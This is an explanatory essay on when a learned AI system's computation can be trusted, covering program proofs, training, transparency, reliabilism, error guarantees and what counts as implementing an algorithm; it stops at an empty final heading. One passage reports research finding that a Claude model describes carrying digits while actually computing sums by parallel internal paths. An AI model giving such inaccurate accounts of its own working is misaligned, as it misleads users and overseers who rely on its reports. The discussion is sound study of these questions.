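# What Makes a Learned AI System's Computation Trustworthy

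## What is a trusted computation, and what changes when the program is learned?

A computation turns an input into an output by a series of small steps. Trusting it means having good reason to believe that the output is what it should be. For most of the history of computing, people wrote the program's steps, so they could reason about them and check that the machine carried them out. Nobody wrote the steps of the neural networks that now translate, recognise images and hold conversations. Instead, a training process adjusted millions or billions of numbers until the outputs looked right on examples. Trust in a network therefore needs other grounds, and researchers have proposed several, including testing, mathematical proof, study of the network's internals, records of the run and separate checks of the answer. These support different conclusions, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one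 conclusion for evidence for another.

### Why people trust an ordinary program

Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 84 and 36, the first step is to divide 84 by 36, which leaves a remainder of 12. The next step is to divide 36 by 12, which leaves a remainder of 0, so the answer is 12.

"The largest number that divides both" is a specification. It states what the output should be for each input, independent of any system, but not how to find it. A procedure, or algorithm, gives the method as a finite description of elementary steps and their order. A short argument shows that the procedure meets the specification. Any number that divides 84 and 36 also divides the remainder when 84 is divided by 36, and any number that divides 36 and that remainder also divides 84. Each step therefore replaces the pair with a smaller pair that has the same common divisors.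 The remainders keep shrinking and cannot fall below zero, so the process stops. The same argument applies to pairs of numbers that nobody has tried.

Written steps still leave things out. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's method, one using remainders and one using repeated subtraction, and points out that the text of the remainder version doesn't specify what "mod" means or whether x and y are integers or, for example, polynomials.

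Alan Turing explained how to organise such an argument for a machine in a talk at Cambridge in June 1949. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, treats the talk as the beginning of the field. Turing started from long addition. Someone checking that 1374, 5906, 6719, 4337 and 7768 add up to 26104 must do the whole sum at one sitting, because of the carries. If the person who did the sum also writes down the column totals (34, 17, 29 and 23, from right to left), the checker can confirm each total separately and then do one small addition. Turing wanted programmers to help checkers in the same way, by writing assertions about the machine's state at marked points. The checker confirms that the assertions at the start and the stop agree with the claim made for the whole routine, and that each step of the program leads from one assertion to the next. To show that the machine halts,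 the programmer also names a quantity that keeps decreasing until it does. Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969 developed the idea into program logics.

Turing's example was a routine for factorials, and he openly ignored the condition that the result had to stay below 2 to the power 40. Gaps like this are common. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) also uses a factorial program, and follows it from its specification ("to obtain the factorial of an integer") through an algorithm and C code to hardware with enough memory. The specification includes negative integers, but the algorithm subtracts 1 until it reaches 0, which it never does if it starts from −1. Anyone can see this by reading the program, which is a few lines long.

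A compiler translates the program into machine instructions, and a faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C, has a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves observably as the source program should, provided the program does nothing that C leaves undefined. People have nevertheless found bugs in CompCert, some of which could have produced wrong code without warning. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) explains how this is possible. The proof depends on a trusted base, the parts that must be correct for a check to be meaningful. These include the formal models of C and of the processor's instructions, the tool that converts code from the proof assistant Coq into the language OCaml, and the core of Coq itself, in which developers have found about one critical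 bug a year. A typo can also undermine the proof. If a programmer declares a natural number n with n < 0 instead of n < 10, Coq can prove anything, because no such number exists and any statement follows from a contradiction.

Monniaux and Boulmé do not think this makes the proof worthless. They consider it highly unlikely that a bug in Coq would accidentally let through a bad optimisation that inspection and testing had also missed. They also explain that the programs that construct proofs for Coq are outside the trusted base, however complicated or unreliable they are, because the small core rechecks whatever they produce.

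### What training changes

A neural network is a very large arithmetic expression. Its basic unit takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. With inputs 2 and 5 and weights 0.5 and −0.1, the total is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so the unit outputs 0.5. A layer is a set of these units side by side, and the outputs of one layer become inputs to the next. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The numbers the units compute for a given input are called activations.

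Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes training as an automated search for a function that approximates the one behind the observed data. A conventional program runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then works backwards through the layers (back-propagation) to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Afterwards, the developers test the network on examples kept out of training. If it does well, they have what Duede calls inductive support for thinking that it will probably do well on more cases of the same kind.

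A language model is a network that continues text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, often with some randomness, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. Many models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate working before the answer. Each token of this working becomes input for later tokens, so the model can use it as scratch paper. A model can also call tools, such as a calculator. It writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software runs the tool and inserts the result into the text. Even if the calculator is a trustworthy conventional program, it can't correct wrong numbers in the request.

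Some of the usual checks still work for a learned program. The code that runs a network is a conventional program with a clear specification (multiply, add, apply the rule), and engineers can check it and its compiler in the usual ways. But this code is the same whether the network produces a good translation or gibberish. The weights determine which it produces, and no person wrote them as a series of steps. So there are no written steps for how the network translates, and no argument from such steps that its translations will be correct.

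Often there is no full specification either. For example, nobody can write down the right summary of every possible letter. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, argue that a learned model has no proper functional specification at all, because whatever specification it has comes from the training process. They conclude that one should judge the training data, the training program and the resulting model as a single system. This seems right about where the model's behaviour comes from, but less convincing as a claim about the standards for judging it. Addition had a specification before anyone trained a network, and a model's sums can meet or fail it regardless of what was in the training data. But we have no derivation of the model's weights from that specification.

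As Duede points out, a network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone who has the weights can inspect all of them. A person with enough patience could redo every multiplication by hand and get the same probabilities, but would still have no reason to think the answer is correct. Turing expected something like this in 1950, when he remarked that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what went on inside it.

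### Four claims about one sum

Suppose someone asks a language model for 36 + 59 and gets 95. At least four different things might be true.

The claim about the answer is that 95 is correct, and anyone can check it on paper. The claim about the function covers a stated range of inputs, such as the claim that the model adds every pair of two-digit numbers correctly. There are 8,100 such pairs, so a tester could try them all if the wording is fixed and the randomness is switched off. There are far too many pairs of twenty-digit numbers to do the same.

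The claim about the mechanism is that the model reaches its outputs by a stated procedure, such as adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises research into how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum internally. The research found paths working in parallel, one computing the rough size of the answer and another its exact last digit. Yet when a user asks how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The research method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the picture of parallel paths is incomplete, but the written explanation is still poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

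The claim about the run is that a stated model produced this output from a stated input and settings. A user who sees "95" on a website usually has no evidence for this claim except the provider's statement.

In the table, the function claim is about all two-digit pairs, and the mechanism claim is about column addition with a carry. Both claims are about the model the provider names. The cases are invented, though the top row is close to what Anthropic found.

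| Case | Answer | Function | Mechanism | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model combines a rough size with a last digit, adds all pairs correctly and prints 95 | true | true | false | true |
| The model prints 95 whatever the question | true | false | false | true |
| The model adds by columns and carries, but with 14 stored as the total of 6 + 9, and prints 94 | false | false | true | true |
| The named model adds perfectly by columns; the provider runs a cheaper model, which also prints 95 | true | true | true | false |
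| The named model adds perfectly by columns; the provider runs a cheaper model, which prints 85 | false | true | true | false |

Some of the claims follow from others. If the named model adds every two-digit pair correctly, and that model produced this output from this input, then the output is correct. If a system follows a stated procedure, and someone has shown that the procedure meets the specification, then the system computes the right function. Euclid's method and Turing's assertions rely on this second inference. It is seldom available for a network, so each claim usually needs its own evidence.

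A function claim about a share of inputs is weaker still, because a model that is right on 99 per cent of sums may be wrong on the one a person asks about. Buda and colleagues cite the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data and perform equally well on tests but contradict one another on individual cases. The same claim about the share can therefore be true of two models that give a person different answers to the same question.

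### Malfunction, or the wrong program run correctly?

Suppose now that the model prints 85. In 1950, Turing distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to. An error of conclusion can arise only when people attach a meaning to the output. A machine that typed "0 = 1" all day might still be working as designed.

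Philosophers returned to the subject much later. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, proposed a taxonomy of computational errors in which malfunction, as philosophers of technology use the word, is only one type. As Buda and colleagues summarize it, the taxonomy includes conceptual mistakes, such as a designer misreading what the client wanted; failures, such as an algorithm implementing a specification badly; slips in the code; and operational malfunctions, which are hardware faults during a run. Every error except a hardware fault can be traced to someone's work.

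Floridi and colleagues concluded from this picture that a particular copy of a program cannot malfunction. Badly designed software does not do what its makers intended, but it may still follow the design they gave it. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, extends the point to hardware. A component that outputs a signal only when both its inputs are on computes AND. If its sensitivity drifts until one input is enough, it computes OR instead. Dewhurst accepts that the component is then faulty but denies that it computes wrongly, because it still responds as its present structure determines.

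On this view, a network that prints 85 with its weights and hardware intact has correctly run the wrong program. This is true but uninformative, because the same would hold for any other output. With a written program, the diagnosis at least prompts programmers to look for the faulty line, but a network has no such line. Buda and colleagues classify errors in the training data or the training program as design errors of the whole system. This covers some cases but not all, because on their account a system can be functionally correct and still produce wrong outputs. In their example, a face recognition system meant to classify people by gender traits is functionally correct when it labels a man with feminine features as female, even though the label is wrong.

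Turing's original category, "errors of conclusion", fits trained networks better than the later term "errors of design". One of his examples was a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, a method that must be expected to give false results occasionally. Such a machine can reach a false conclusion even if nobody made a mistake in building it. A trained network is roughly this kind of machine.

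Randomness complicates the diagnosis further. When a conventional program gives a wrong result, engineers often run it again. If the error disappears, they may suspect the hardware, and if it returns, they suspect the program. But a language model that assigns 95 a probability of 0.98 and 85 a probability of 0.01 will print 85 about once in a hundred tries even when nothing is broken. The claim about such a model's function therefore has to be about how often the model is right.

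Calling 85 an error requires a standard from outside the machine, and it is not obvious that the designer can supply one. Anthropic did not design Claude as a calculator, so on a strict reading of its intentions, asking Claude for sums is an unforeseen use. Buda and colleagues describe a similar case, a Japanese retiree named Tatsuo Horiuchi who began painting pictures in Excel. They count an unforeseen use as a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it.

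Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, gives a more radical reason for looking beyond the designer, adapted from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke imagined a function called "quus", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A record of sums on small numbers fits both functions, but for 36 and 59 addition gives 95 and quus gives 5. Manganini argues that existing theories of correctness cannot settle which function a computing device implements, and that correctness depends on how far the uses and demands of the people around the device converge. They converge almost completely for addition, so 85 is a wrong answer to 36 + 59 whatever the training data contained. They may not converge for the summary of a letter, since a lawyer and a relative of the sender could want different things from it. Until somebody settles whom the summary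 is for, there is no definite answer to whether the model got it wrong.

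## Must someone be able to follow the steps?

People agree about the right answer to 36 + 59, but someone who reads "95" on a screen still needs a reason to believe it. Philosophers have defended two main views of what that reason must be. Some say that somebody must be able to inspect the computation and follow its steps. Others say the answer only has to come from a process that is usually right, even if nobody can follow it. Three mathematicians have since proposed a stricter test, under which a computation deserves trust only if it comes with a guaranteed limit on its error.

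### What it takes to follow a computation

The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied much of the vocabulary in his writing about computer simulations. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" (quoted in Durán and Formanek 2018, *Grounds for trust*). It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

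Durán and Formanek take the relevant elements to be the steps of an argument that justifies the result. To know the steps, a person must have access to them and be able to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. What counts as a single step depends on the person. For example, someone who already understands a processor's basic circuits can take their results as given and follow a tiny program that prints "hello world" down to the machine code.

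This reading helps explain why a neural network is opaque even to someone who can inspect every weight. The network's multiplications are not steps in an argument that its output is correct.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, denies that speed is the obstacle, since even a simple calculation runs too fast to watch and people can still examine it afterwards. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

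- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of how the program actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

A system can have one without the others. Climate modellers, for example, join many smaller models with patches that have no theoretical motive and serve only to make the combined model work. The patches make it hard even for people who can read the code to say which algorithm the combined model follows. For neural networks, Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the training program is transparent enough for students to write one as an exercise, but in general nobody knows what algorithm the trained network follows or how its weights realise it.

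Creel wants transparency partly because it helps people find faults they could not find by checking results. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have considered using neural networks to decide which particle collisions to record. Of the 600 million collisions detected each second, about 100 are kept, so a sorting mistake could discard the interesting ones without leaving a trace. Humphreys thought that where opacity can't be removed, computational science should stop insisting on transparency and improve its models by trial and error. Creel thinks this is premature, because partial transparency is often available and may be all that a task needs.

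### Proofs that nobody can read

Mathematicians faced this problem in 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to work through. Nobody has found a proof that people can check without a computer.

Duede and Davey recount the dispute that followed. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepts the theorem also relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. Pure reasoning can't establish a premise about the reliability of equipment. Tymoczko concluded that people know the four-colour theorem the way they know the result of an experiment.

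Tyler Burge rejected this in 1998 by comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may rely on her memory of having proved a lemma that morning. Burge holds that she is inferring the theorem from the remembered reasoning, not experimenting on her own brain, and that she is entitled to do so unless there is reason to doubt the memory. In his view, Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it did what they would have done, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which case it was on and what it was checking.

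This asks for much less than Humphreys's definition does. Appel and Haken had to understand the procedure, but they did not have to survey the run. Burge contrasts their position with that of people who listen to a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody understands. A long record of true theorems would give them good inductive grounds for believing the next one, but Duede and Davey don't think that this would amount to mathematical knowledge. They put neural networks in the same category as the genius. Suppose a network learns to tell graphs that can be coloured with four colours from graphs that can't, never makes a mistake in tests, and then passes all 1,834 cases. On their view this would be strong evidence for the theorem, but mathematicians would still not know it as they know a theorem they have proved. (If a network also writes out a formal proof, a transparent checking program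 can supply what is missing.)

Part of Tymoczko's premise still holds on Burge's account. Duede and Davey accept that people had to test the computer and the program before they could regard the machine as carrying out their reasoning, but they don't count those tests among the grounds for the theorem. Whichever side is right, the tests in Appel and Haken's case need to show only that the machine follows a procedure whose correctness people can establish by argument. There is no such argument for the imagined network, so tests are the only grounds for trusting it.

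No one needs to be able to follow a network's steps if nothing depends on its output. Duede describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from geometric ones. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and further analysis identified the three geometric quantities that mattered most. The mathematicians used these to formulate a conjecture, which they then refined and proved. The theorem depends on the proof, so the network's opacity does not weaken it.

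### Trusting a reliable process

The rival view comes from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup is likely to be good too, which isn't true of a bad machine that made a good cup by luck.

Durán and Formanek adapt this into computational reliabilism, which holds that a person's belief about the results of a computer simulation is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. Theoperson doesn't have to follow the simulation's steps, but the simulation has to give trustworthy results most of the time.

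Somebody must still find out whether m is reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification means checking that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation means comparing its results with measurements. Another source is robustness analysis, in which researchers check whether models built in different ways agree, as when they compared two quite different simulations of an epidemic in Italy. A third is the history of which methods have succeeded and failed. The fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

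Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that a reliable process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add this requirement because scientists have to defend their methods. For instance, a simulation that depends on random numbers is no better than the program that generates them. But the methods used to show that the program is reliable need support too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

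In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm has a standing tendency to produce true outputs most of the time, which a good track record suggests but does not prove. Durán describes three types of "reliability indicator" that provide evidence of this tendency. Technical indicators include accuracy, error rates, data handling and performance on unfamiliar inputs. Scientific indicators concern how well the system incorporates established concepts, theories and expert knowledge. Social indicators include replication, debate and acceptance by the relevant community. No indicator guarantees reliability, and their importance varies by case. The 2026 version of the chapter refers to a reliable "algorithmic system" to include the people and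 practices around the program.

A face classifier shows why Durán wants more than accuracy. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate convicted or wanted criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how often a network ranks a random photograph from one group above a random one from the other, though Durán reads the score as meaning that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had evidently found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that its output justifies believing that someone is a criminal, because the system has no connection with what is known about crime, law or psychology.

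This is in some tension with a definition that requires only true outputs most of the time. The best way to resolve it is probably to treat the scientific and social indicators as evidence about cases outside the test, because the network may separate these two collections of photographs very well and still be useless for judging strangers.

The distinction between "internal" and "external" evidence is also less sharp than it sounds. Verification, for example, means examining the program. Durán's own model of a trusted instrument, the microscope, is reliable partly because its makers used the laws of optics to build it, even though its users need not know any optics.

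### Right 99 per cent of the time, for whom?

Suppose a system classifies scans for 100,000 patients, and 1,000 of them have a rare condition that changes how their scans look. The system is right for 99 per cent of all patients, but for only 60 per cent of those with the condition. It makes 400 of its 1,000 mistakes on this one per cent of patients, and is right for about 99.4 per cent of the others.

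A doctor now reads the result "benign" for a patient with the rare condition. The process that produced it can be described as "this system reading a scan", which is 99 per cent reliable, or as "this system reading a scan of someone with the condition", which is 60 per cent reliable. Both descriptions are true, so we can't use reliabilism to judge the doctor's belief until we choose between them. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem or, in debates about reliabilism, the generality problem. Always choosing the narrowest description doesn't solve it, because adding enough detail shrinks the class to this one scan. The system is either always right or always wrong about that scan, so "reliable" would mean no more than "correct".

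Durán would reply that a reliable system is one that does well over an appropriate range of cases, so the doctor's belief is unjustified if the patient falls outside that range. IBM's Watson for Oncology had a good reputation in the United States for recommending cancer treatments, although reporters found many of the claims about it exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. The social indicators help to find the limits of the range. After the BenevolentAI system pointed researchers to the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, other scientists warned that it could harm patients with weak immune systems, and the original team largely accepted their concerns.

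This is a good reply when somebody has noticed the subgroup. But a random test of 1,000 patients would include only about ten people with the condition, and about four mistakes among them would be easy to overlook. It may also be unclear which comparison people want. Durán cites a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The statistics were accurate, but they reflected differences in the care patients receive based on their histories. Doctors had assumed the model was predicting what would happen if everyone received the same care.

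In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato argues that statistics alone can never settle such questions. Statistical methods work well for errors whose distribution is known, but other errors come from unrepresentative data or a wrong model, and people can estimate those only by making further assumptions. More data would not remove the need for these assumptions, just as no record of small sums could settle whether a device computes addition or quus. Scorzato therefore holds that assessing a model's reliability requires being able to examine its assumptions, and that the complexity of deep networks makes this difficult. Scorzato warns that networks can misclassify images altered too slightly for people to notice, while reporting more than 99 per cent confidence.

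Scorzato makes an exception for uses where somebody checks each result independently. Intelligible assumptions may also not give much protection. Scorzato notes that Newtonian mechanics passed its tests for over two centuries before people discovered its limits, and few assumptions are easier to examine than Newton's laws.

### Trusting instruments and experts

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, but that being able to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient. Shen's cases include doctors who rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, patients with a new pacemaker who check their pulse at first and gradually stop, and spectators who bet on chess players whose reasoning they could not follow.

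For Shen, trust always concerns a particular job. A "contract" specifies the kind of data the model will receive, the tasks it should perform on that data and what counts as success. Judging whether a model is trustworthy means estimating how likely it is to fulfil the contract. Because the contract covers only the model's behaviour, anyone who can run the model on any data can gather the evidence without looking inside. Looking inside a complicated system is also not enough. Programmers test code even after reading it carefully, and Donald Knuth once warned users about bugs in a program that he had proved correct but not tried.

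The first half of the argument largely follows from the definition of trust. If a contract can mention only behaviour, evidence about behaviour must be enough in principle, though Shen concedes that gathering it may take enormous effort. The second half is a claim about complicated models, since Shen accepts that for a simple model and a simple contract, knowing the internals can be enough without running the model.

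The everyday examples also differ in who understands the process. A doctor does not understand the electrocardiogram machine but can rely on the engineers who do. This example shows that users can rely on a machine without understanding it, which few people would deny. The chess player is closer to a neural network and to Burge's genius, because even the player may be unable to explain a good move fully. People reasonably trust such experts, but mostly for the kind of game they have seen them play.

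So the strict transparency standard is too demanding if it makes understanding a condition of all justified trust. Looking inside a system is still useful, as one of Shen's own examples shows. Researchers found that an image classifier relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so they could predict that it would fail on sauce without a spoon and on spoons without sauce, subgroups that nobody might otherwise have thought to test. For the doctor in the previous example, such a discovery could be the quickest way to learn that the 99 per cent figure does not apply to the patient.

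### A guaranteed limit on the error

*Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2025) approaches trust through the theory of what machines can compute. It starts from a problem whose answer is defined mathematically, as a function from inputs to outputs. Its definition of transparency has little to do with human understanding. An implementation is transparent if moving the algorithm onto a machine does not change the function. In particular, the result must not depend on how the machine represents the input.

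The condition matters because computers can't store most real numbers exactly. The standard model of a digital computer is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. It can't hold all the digits of π, but it can work with a sequence of fractions that approach π at a known rate, with the k-th fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of the true value. A function is computable if a Turing machine can turn any such sequence for x into one for f(x). A user can then set any error limit, and the machine will work out how precise the input must be and stop with an answer within that limit. For example, to triple a number to within 2⁻ᵏ, an input accurate to within 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ is enough, because tripling the number also triples the error, to at most three quarters of 2⁻ᵏ.

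A Blum-Shub-Smale machine, or BSS machine, is an imaginary device that can hold any real number exactly and add, multiply and compare real numbers without error. Boche and colleagues use it as an idealised model of analog computing, in which physical quantities represent numbers directly.

They compare the two machines on inverse problems, such as reconstructing a medical image from a scan. The scanner produces measurements y = Ax + e, where x is the image, A describes how the scanner samples it and e is noise. There are fewer measurements than unknowns, so many images fit them. One common method, basis pursuit, considers the images that fit to within a set tolerance and picks one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Another, the lasso, minimises a weighted combination of that sum and the error in fitting the measurements.

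A simpler case than theirs shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are two unknowns and one exact measurement, ax₁ + bx₂ = 10, with a and b both very close to 1. If a is slightly larger, setting x₂ to zero gives the smallest sum, and the answer is roughly (10, 0). If b is slightly larger, the answer is roughly (0, 10). A Turing machine that receives increasingly accurate approximations of a and b may never determine which is larger, so it can't safely choose either answer. A BSS machine can choose because it compares a and b exactly.

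Boche and colleagues report that no Turing machine can solve basis pursuit or the lasso for every A and y of a given size, when the tolerance or weight is fixed within certain ranges. In general, no Turing machine can even approximate the solutions beyond a certain accuracy. The proof shows that a machine that could do this could also decide which whole numbers belong to a certain set, which no Turing machine can do. A BSS machine can solve basis pursuit for real numbers. It can't solve the usual "square root" version of the lasso because it can't compute square roots, which Turing machines can approximate to any accuracy. It can solve the version that squares the misfit, because squaring removes the root.

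These results concern the difficulty of finding weights that would solve every problem of the given kind, not the reliability of digital computers when they run neural networks. Boche and colleagues also show that both kinds of machine can compute a trained network's output, as long as they can compute its activation function, the simple rule that each unit applies to its total.

Both machines are idealisations. Real chips have limited precision, memory and time, which the analysis leaves out. Digital hardware can't implement a BSS machine on the real numbers, and physical noise may prevent any device from doing so. Even where a BSS solution exists, it could take far too long to be useful. The negative result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible input, so we can't infer from it how often a hospital's software produces a bad image. Boche and colleagues add that inverse problems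 are unusually tidy, because A is known, and that their conclusions may not carry over to other uses of deep learning. They also accept that people might adopt systems without such a guarantee because those systems do better on average, such as self-driving cars that have fewer accidents.

### What each standard asks for

The standards differ most clearly when applied to the four claims about 36 + 59. The error-control standard assumes that the machine runs the stated algorithm, so it provides no further information about the run. It also requires a mathematically defined target, such as addition.

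| Claim | Access to the workings | Computational reliabilism | Guaranteed error control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: 95 is correct | A calculation whose steps someone can follow, or a procedure someone understands | A process that is usually right on sums of this kind, with indicators to support it | An error limit for this output; below one half, it fixes the whole number |
| Function: all two-digit sums are correct | A known procedure and an argument that it always gives the sum | Evidence across the whole range, including unusual pairs; "usually right" is not enough for "all" | A proof that the limit holds for every pair |
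| Mechanism: the model adds by columns and carries | Knowledge of the algorithm and of how the weights realise it | A reliable method for finding out what networks do inside | Nothing |
| Run: the named model produced this 95 | Knowledge of the program, input and hardware used on this occasion | A reliable way of recording or reporting which model ran | Nothing |

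## When does a network count as carrying out a step-by-step procedure?

To make a claim about the mechanism, we need to state a procedure and have some way to test whether the system follows it. When a child adds 36 and 59 on paper, a teacher can see the carried 1. If a conventional program does the addition, a programmer can point to the line of code that carries. A network has only activations, so we have to decide what would count as a carry before we search for one.

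The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that computes. A supermarket cash register illustrates them (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). At the top level, the register adds. At the middle level, it represents numbers in some notation, such as decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and works on them step by step. With decimal numerals, it adds the least significant digits first and carries. At the bottom level, it consists of gears or silicon circuits. A procedure belongs to the middle level. For a trained network, we have a full description of the bottom level and can test the top level, but nobody wrote down the middle one.

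### "It is all matrix multiplication"

In a simple sense, every network carries out a step-by-step procedure. Running a network means multiplying by one matrix after another, each a grid of numbers holding one layer's weights, and applying a fixed rule between multiplications. That description is finite and specifies elementary steps and their order, so it meets the definition of an algorithm.

Seiller accepts that one could call a network's list of matrices an algorithm, but argues that it is uninformative, because people expect an algorithm to be an intelligible description they can pass on to others. The list only copies out the weights, so it is as long as the network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) add that people can know every low-level causal fact about a network without understanding why it behaves as it does.

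### Algorithms and the programs that implement them

We need an account of what an algorithm is apart from any particular program. Yuri Gurevich describes algorithms as abstract state machines. Each state is a mathematical structure, meaning some objects with functions and relations defined on them, and each step changes some of the functions' values. In Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two numbers, the state includes the current x and y. As long as y is not zero, a step sets x to the old y, and y to the remainder when the old x is divided by the old y. Yiannis Moschovakis instead describes algorithms as recursors, which are systems of equations that refer to themselves. Euclid's method then becomes an equation in which gcd(x, y) is x if y is zero and gcd(y, x mod y) otherwise.

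Seiller objects that Gurevich's machines do not clearly separate an algorithm from a program and lack a formal notion of implementation. Seiller considers Moschovakis's recursors closer to what people mean by an algorithm, but says they cover only recursive functions and don't deal properly with how a machine represents the data.

Seiller represents an algorithm as a finite graph whose points are the stages of the procedure and whose arrows each name an operation on the data. In Euclid's method, one arrow can be followed only when y is not zero and leads to the remainder step, and another can be followed only when y is zero and leads to the end. The names can refer to operations on one kind of data, such as whole numbers, or to any operations that obey certain axioms. In the second case, Euclid's method for whole numbers and Euclid's method for polynomials count as one algorithm. A program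 implements the algorithm if someone could build it by replacing every arrow with a smaller program that performs the named operation.

Under this definition, any program that implements the subtraction version of Euclid's method also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. Starting from 84 and 36, the remainder version computes 12 and then 0. The subtraction version computes 48 on the way to 12, and then 24 and 12 on the way to 0. A program that implements the remainder version doesn't necessarily implement the subtraction version, because it could find the remainders by long division.

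The subtraction program implements both algorithms, so an algorithm can't be a class of equivalent programs, because each program would then belong to only one class. Implementation orders algorithms from less to more specific (mathematicians call this a preorder). Asking for "the" procedure a network follows can therefore be misleading, since a network might implement "add the units, then the tens" and also a more detailed procedure for each of those steps.

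### Explainability as a short description

Seiller suggests that people who want a network explained want an algorithm much shorter than the network. To formalize this, Seiller fixes a function f that grows more slowly than n, such as the square root, so that f(n)/n approaches zero as n grows. A program of size n has a succinct algorithm if it implements an algorithm of size at most f(n). Seiller considers having such an algorithm a strong form of explainability.

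Most programs don't have a succinct algorithm, because there are far fewer short descriptions than programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ descriptions of 500 bits or less. If a fixed method turns each description into one program, the short descriptions cover less than one program in 2⁴⁹⁹. Seiller concludes that the share of programs with succinct algorithms tends to zero as programs grow, and that we should not expect generic weights to have one.

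This argument needs the fixed method because, without it, a graph with a single arrow named "compute the output" would be a short algorithm for every program, since the whole program could replace the arrow. So the result depends on agreeing beforehand which operations count as elementary.

The counting argument also concerns weights picked at random, and trained weights are not picked that way. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite research suggesting that networks tend to learn compressible solutions, and that some begin by memorising examples and gradually replace this with a general method. The counting argument therefore doesn't establish whether a particular trained network has a short description, but it does mean that anyone who claims the network has one needs evidence.

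### Can a rock add?

Suppose a rock is warming in the sun, and its temperature at four successive moments is 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees. We could write a key in which 20.0 stands for "add 6 and 9", 20.1 for "write 5 and carry 1", 20.2 for "add 3, 5 and the carried 1", and 20.3 for "write 9, so the answer is 95". According to this key, the rock has added 36 and 59 by columns.

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made what philosophers call triviality arguments. They argued against the idea, which Putnam had helped introduce in the 1960s, that a system carries out a computation whenever some mapping matches its successive states to those of the computation. If such a mapping were enough, almost any object would carry out almost any computation, and a wall, in Searle's example, would run a word processor. It would then be true but uninformative to say that a network adds numbers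 column by column.

David Chalmers replied that the causal structure has to match too. He describes a computation's state as having several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the physical parts must influence one another as the computation requires, even in situations that never arise. The rock fails this test. Erasing the carried 1 during column addition would change the answer to 85, but no change to the rock's temperature at the second moment would have that effect, because the key doesn't match any state of the rock to 85. Whoever wrote the key did the addition, and the key can't be used to add other numbers, such as 37 and 59.

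### Intervening and translating

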